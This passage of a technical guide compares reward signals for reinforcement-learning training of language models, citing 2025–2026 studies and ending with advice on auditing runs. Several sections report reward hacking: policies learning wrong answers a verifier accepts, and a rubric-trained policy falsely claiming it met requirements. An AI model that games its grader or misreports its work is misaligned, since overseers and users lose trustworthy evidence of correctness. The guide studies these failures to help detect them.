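| More elaborate than the right one | 28.4% | −0.43 |

The average is 0.21. At that level, training would slowly improve the policy if the verifier's errors were random. But if a policy's wrong answers to a problem are more elaborate than its right ones, this verifier would tend to reinforce the wrong ones. Newer reward models do much better on such pairs, though a policy in training may develop styles that the test doesn't include.

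Some style biases may do limited harm. If every answer becomes equally elaborate, elaboration no longer affects comparisons within a group, and those comparisons then depend on how well the verifier judges answers of the same style. A bias is more dangerous when the favoured feature tends to accompany mistakes, such as a confident claim to have checked a result that is wrong.

Developers can use the conditional advantage to help tell these cases apart before training. Suppose a policy is right on 50% of problems with known answers. If its longer answers are right 60% of the time, their conditional advantage is 0.2, and a verifier's bias towards length would more likely cause a plateau than a collapse. If answers that claim to have checked the result are right only 35% of the time, their conditional advantage is −0.3, and a verifier that rewards the claim could drive accuracy down. Developers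 would need to repeat the measurement during training, because a policy that learns to add the claim to every answer changes how often the claim is true.

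## Choosing a training reward when no exact check covers the task

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can't show whether training against it will make a policy more correct. A direct test is to train two policies on the same problems, one against an exact check and one against a preference reward model, and grade both with exact checks. Yin, Fu and colleagues did this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), using Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model.

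Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings, and took about three hours on eight processors. On competition mathematics problems, the reward was either 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, or the score from the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had no access to the reference answer. Another run used the reward model on general chat requests. The last two columns of the table show how a language model judged the policy's replies to open-ended requests against those of older GPT-4 models.

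| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On the mathematics prompts, the reward model did almost as well as the exact check, trailing by five problems out of 500 on MATH500. When the team repeated a different run with a new random seed, its MATH500 score changed by 2.0 points and its AIME score by 1.5, so both mathematics gaps could be mostly chance. The MBPP gap is larger, and the two runs had identical MBPP scores. But with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the MBPP gap disappeared and the MATH500 gap grew to 2.6 points.

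### Why the gap may be larger elsewhere

The chat run suggests that much of the improvement depended little on recognizing correct mathematics. Only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet its policy reached 79.2% on MATH500. Training probably brought out abilities that the base model already had. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Yin and colleagues report no run with random rewards, so their results don't show how much of the gain required an informative score.

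They attribute the gains to better reasoning, because the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. But their count of reasoning errors included answers that kept repeating the same few characters, so part of the drop may come from less repetition.

Skywork-Reward-V2 is also unusual among preference models because the people who labeled its core data could use search engines and language models to check answers. A model trained on votes from people without these tools might do worse.

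The runs lasted only 60 rounds of sampling and updating, and overoptimization often appears later. Code results may have shown early signs of it. Between the fifth and fifteenth pass through the prompts, MBPP accuracy fell from 59.9% to 57.6% with the mathematics reward model and from 60.6% to 56.4% with the chat reward model, while it stayed at about 61% with the exact check. A run with a learned verifier that compared answers with references also lost three points, so the decline wasn't specific to preference rewards.

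Aggarwal and colleagues found a clearer gap with the same reward model. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, which had already had extensive post-training, and trained it with GRPO on 3,000 problems with easily checked answers. Its average score over five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 39.6% with an exact check and to 37.3% with Skywork-Reward-V2, about half the gain.

A preference reward can evidently preserve correctness in some settings, but a developer can't count on it. It makes sense to use more direct evidence of correctness wherever the task allows, and to use preferences only for the rest.

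### Exact checks for the parts that have one

Many tasks without a complete check have parts that a program can grade. A request for a 200-word summary of a company's accounts has no single right answer, but a program can count the words and compare the figures with the source. A developer can also send prompts with numerical answers to a program and the rest to a learned judge.

Exact checks may cover fewer tasks than expected. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

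An exact check loses most of its value as a training reward when it is used on answers it can't reliably check. In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, the exact check added 4.4 points when the training problems had easily checked answers, but only 0.5 points on 3,000 problems whose answers it couldn't reliably handle.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

If experts have written reference answers, a language model can judge whether a new answer means the same thing. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem.

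Such a judge can recognize correct answers that rule-based checks reject. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, the popular program math-verify rejected −4in when the reference answer was −4ni. It also rejected a correct infinite product because the answer used m where the reference used n.

One study compared verifiers on the 168 answers on which math-verify and o3 disagreed, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base using three of those verifiers as rewards. Before training, the model averaged 13.3 on tests with several answer formats.

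| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Policy trained on mostly numerical answers | Policy trained on complex expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The 6% figure makes math-verify look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the test included only cases where it disagreed with a strong judge. The training results are more informative. The choice of verifier made little difference for numerical answers, but for complex expressions, training worked with some verifiers and not others.

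The small verifier's judgments matched people's far more often than math-verify's did, but training with it produced a much worse policy. The policy's score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. About 17% of the disputed answers the verifier accepted were wrong, and the policy may have learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier would accept. The same verifier did no such damage on numerical answers or on the multi-subject questions that Yin and colleagues used. Developers therefore need to test a verifier on the kind of answer it will grade.

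GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage because it had written the reference answers itself, by solving each problem eight times and keeping an answer that at least five attempts produced. If it made the same mistake in most attempts, the reference would be wrong and the verifier would mark that mistake as correct.

The later version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used reference answers that experts had written for college exams. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed closely on whether answers matched these references, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.87, and above 0.85 for school mathematics. Both models also agreed strongly with people on 500 sampled cases. The college references averaged about four words and the mathematics references 30 to 50, so these results are limited evidence of how well the models would judge longer arguments.

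Their verifier reads the reference and only the last line of the policy's answer. Persuasive reasoning further up can't sway it, though it can't catch faulty reasoning there either. The verifier outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch, and the reward is the probability it gives to 1:

$$r = \frac{P(1)}{P(0)+P(1)}$$

A policy trained on this graded reward with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 31.2% accuracy on the college questions, compared with 27.3% when the verifier gave only 0 or 1.

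As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the learned verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching. With exact matching, more data further trained the policy to satisfy a check that rejected correct answers when their wording differed from the reference.

These numbers may favour the learned verifier, because Qwen2.5-72B both supplied its training labels and graded the final policies. On five outside mathematics tests, the learned verifier beat exact matching by only one point.

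### Rubrics judged item by item

Some tasks have no reference answer, but people can still list what a good answer must do. This list, or rubric, splits one broad judgement into several narrow ones, some of which may be easy to check.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, which uses one small language model to write a rubric from the request and another to apply it. The first model doesn't see any answers, so the rubric can include a requirement that every answer misses. The second model can run Python code, which helps it check requirements such as word limits.

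ReVeR divides the rubric into hard rules, each scored 0 or 1, and principles, each scored from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ of the hard rules and its average score on the principles is $m$, the reward is

$$S = h + \frac{m}{101}$$

The second term is always less than 1, so good style can't make up for a broken rule. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of Beth's cookie problem in at most 50 words. The hard rules are that the answer must be 6 and the explanation must stay within the limit, and the principles are clarity and tone. An explanation that meets both rules and scores 40 and 60 on the principles gets 2.50. A perfectly clear and friendly explanation that gives 5 as the answer gets at most 1.99.

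A judge with the right rubric can still choose the wrong answer if it lacks a tool to check the rule. One request required the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and the two answers had 16 and 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a rubric-based judge that only reads the answers, had the same rule but chose the answer with 13 every time.

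Training against Rubric-ARM with GRPO made the policy worse at following instructions. The share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction, under a strict check by a program, fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after an adjustment for style. The trained policy also explicitly claimed to have met the requirements in 56 of 541 answers, compared with one before training. Policies trained against ReVeR made such claims at most twice and followed instructions better than the starting policy. Tools can't fully explain the difference, because a policy trained against another judge without tools made only one such claim.

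Rubrics often leave out criteria. ReVeR's rubrics for instruction-following requests covered only 47% of the criteria that experts wrote, and training the rubric writer to predict preferences lowered this to 39%. The lost criteria included plain requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Preference accuracy still rose slightly, so it is a poor guide to whether a rubric is complete.

Language models also make mistakes when they judge individual rubric items. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 language models check 2,458 single criteria that people had labeled. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for records of coding agents at work, about the same as for individual human annotators. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 88.1% on the reports but only 71.6% on the coding records, which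 were much longer. If errors are independent, a judge that is right on 90% of items would get all ten items of a rubric right only 35% of the time.

The most accurate rubric judge does not necessarily train the best policy, either. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared judges while keeping the policy and training settings fixed. Each judge was a small classifier that read a language model's internal state and predicted whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion met.

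| Size of the judge's language model | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Trained policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. Xie and colleagues suggest that the two largest judges gave so many answers nearly full marks that the scores differed too little for GRPO to learn much from them. Because GPT-4o also graded the final policies, team members compared 100 pairs of answers themselves, without knowing which policy had written which. In 72 pairs, they preferred the answer from the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to the one from the untrained policy.

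### A preference score for the rest

A preference reward model is the natural choice for tone, tact and ease of reading, because these are matters of preference. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the chat policy did far better in conversation than any policy trained only against a correctness check. Its longer replies explain part of its lead, but it still scored 14 points higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained on exactly checked mathematics after an adjustment for length and formatting. A second language-model judge also ranked the chat policy first.

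A preference reward is harder to justify for questions that have a right answer but no reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues trained policies on the 3,000 problems whose answers were hard to check, against several judges that did not see the reference answers. Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the competition average only from 35.2% to 36.0%, and another preference reward model, Athene-RM-8B, lowered it to 29.8%. Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before giving a score, raised it to 41.9%.

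Size doesn't fully explain the difference. When the 1.7-billion-parameter starting model served as its own reasoning judge, the average still rose to 38.8%. For such questions, a judge that works through the problem is probably a better first choice than a preference score, as long as the developer checks whether the model is learning to exploit the judge, as happened in other experiments.

### Ways to combine rewards

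The simplest way to combine an exact check with a preference score is to mix prompts and give each kind its own reward. Another is to train in stages. Yin and colleagues tried both methods with mathematics and chat prompts.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, reward model for all | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed prompts, exact check for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
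| Exact check on mathematics, then reward model on chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 59.9 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Reward model on chat, then exact check on mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 57.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

With mixed prompts, using the exact check for the mathematics half improved mathematics and code results a little, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. The team had to divide the reward model's scores by 20 to keep them from outweighing the check's 0 or 1. GRPO would largely avoid this problem, because it standardizes scores separately for each prompt.

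Training on mathematics first gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run. But each stage used a full 5,000 prompts, so the staged policies had twice as much training as the mixed ones. The later stage can also undo some of the gains from the earlier one. Mathematics training after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while training on checkable questions from many subjects lowered it only to 60.4. Using broader prompts in the second stage may preserve more of what the model learned in the first.

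A third option is to train separate policies and average their parameters. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with one policy trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers and another trained on problems with complex expressions. The merged model averaged 33.2, compared with 29.9 for a single policy trained on both. Merging required two full training runs. The rewards were all correctness checks, so it isn't clear that merging would work as well for a correctness policy and a chat policy.

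None of these methods gives the same answer two rewards. When an answer should be both correct and pleasant to read, a developer can add the exact check's score to the preference score or use the exact check as a gate. With a gate, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its preference score, and a correct one earns 1 plus its preference score. The table shows GRPO's advantages for an invented group of four answers, with preference scores between 0 and 1.

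| Answer | Preference score | Check alone | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and curt | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Correct and well explained | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| Wrong and polished | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.09 | −0.98 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.55 | −0.98 |

The sum barely penalizes the polished wrong answer. If all four answers were wrong, the sum would reinforce the most polished one, while the gate would leave the policy unchanged. If all four were correct, both methods would reinforce the more pleasant ones.

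If the reward is gated on the check, a correct answer in notation the check can't parse gets no reward. It would still get its preference score if that score were added to the check result instead. A gate therefore suits checks that rarely reject correct answers.

There is little direct evidence for gates. ReVeR's formula works much like a gate, but Liu and Wang's main experiments don't compare it with plain addition. The closest evidence comes from the RM-NLHF verifiers and *Tulu 3*. The RM-NLHF verifiers' bonus for good reasons worked better when it depended on a correct verdict, and in *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's score to the check made results noisier.

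### Auditing a training run

With any reward, the developer needs evidence of correctness that the policy isn't trained on. Before the run starts, the developer should set aside about 500 problems with known answers that resemble the training task as closely as possible. If the reward doesn't use reference answers in training, it shouldn't use them when scoring the policy's answers to these problems either. Choosing the best checkpoint on this set makes its accuracy look slightly too high, so the developer should get the final figure from a second set, used only once at the end.

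At regular intervals, the policy answers the 500 problems, and the developer records the average reward and the share of correct answers. Small changes in accuracy mean little, because if 60 of the 500 problems switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, chance alone can move accuracy by about 3 points in either direction.

The known problems may not reveal a trick that works only on the rest of the task, so people also need to read outputs from training. A random sample of 400 highly rewarded outputs is enough to measure an error share of 10% to within about 3 points:

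$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

With 100 outputs, the margin of error is about 6 points. Reviewers should have tools and should not see the scores. They should also have enough time, because a policy trained to win approval easily misleads hurried evaluators. A quick reading of far fewer outputs can still expose a common trick. About 10% of the answers from the policy trained against Rubric-ARM claimed to meet the requirements, so a random sample of 30 would have contained at least one such claim 96% of the time. The highest-scoring outputs are also worth reading, but separately, because they don't represent the rest.

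The reviewers' verdicts can then improve the reward. Fresh outputs matter because they contain the current policy's mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B as a judge on answers from the policy it would grade, each labeled right or wrong. Training the policy with this judge raised its competition average from 41.9% to 43.4%. Su and colleagues collected 160,000 judgements while a policy was training and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter verifier. With REINFORCE, a policy trained against this verifier reached 31.2%, compared with 10.9% for one trained against the same model before it had learned from those judgements. After each update, the developer should rescore the old outputs, because scores from two versions of a reward model aren't comparable.

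The last decision is when to stop. The figures below are invented, with accuracy measured on the 500 known problems.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 61% | 65% | 66% | 64% | 60% |

At step 300, accuracy is 2 points below its peak. The drop could be chance, but the reward is still climbing, so the developer should read more outputs. By step 400, accuracy is 6 points below its peak, twice the margin of error. The developer should then stop, return to the policy from step 200, and correct the reward before training further.
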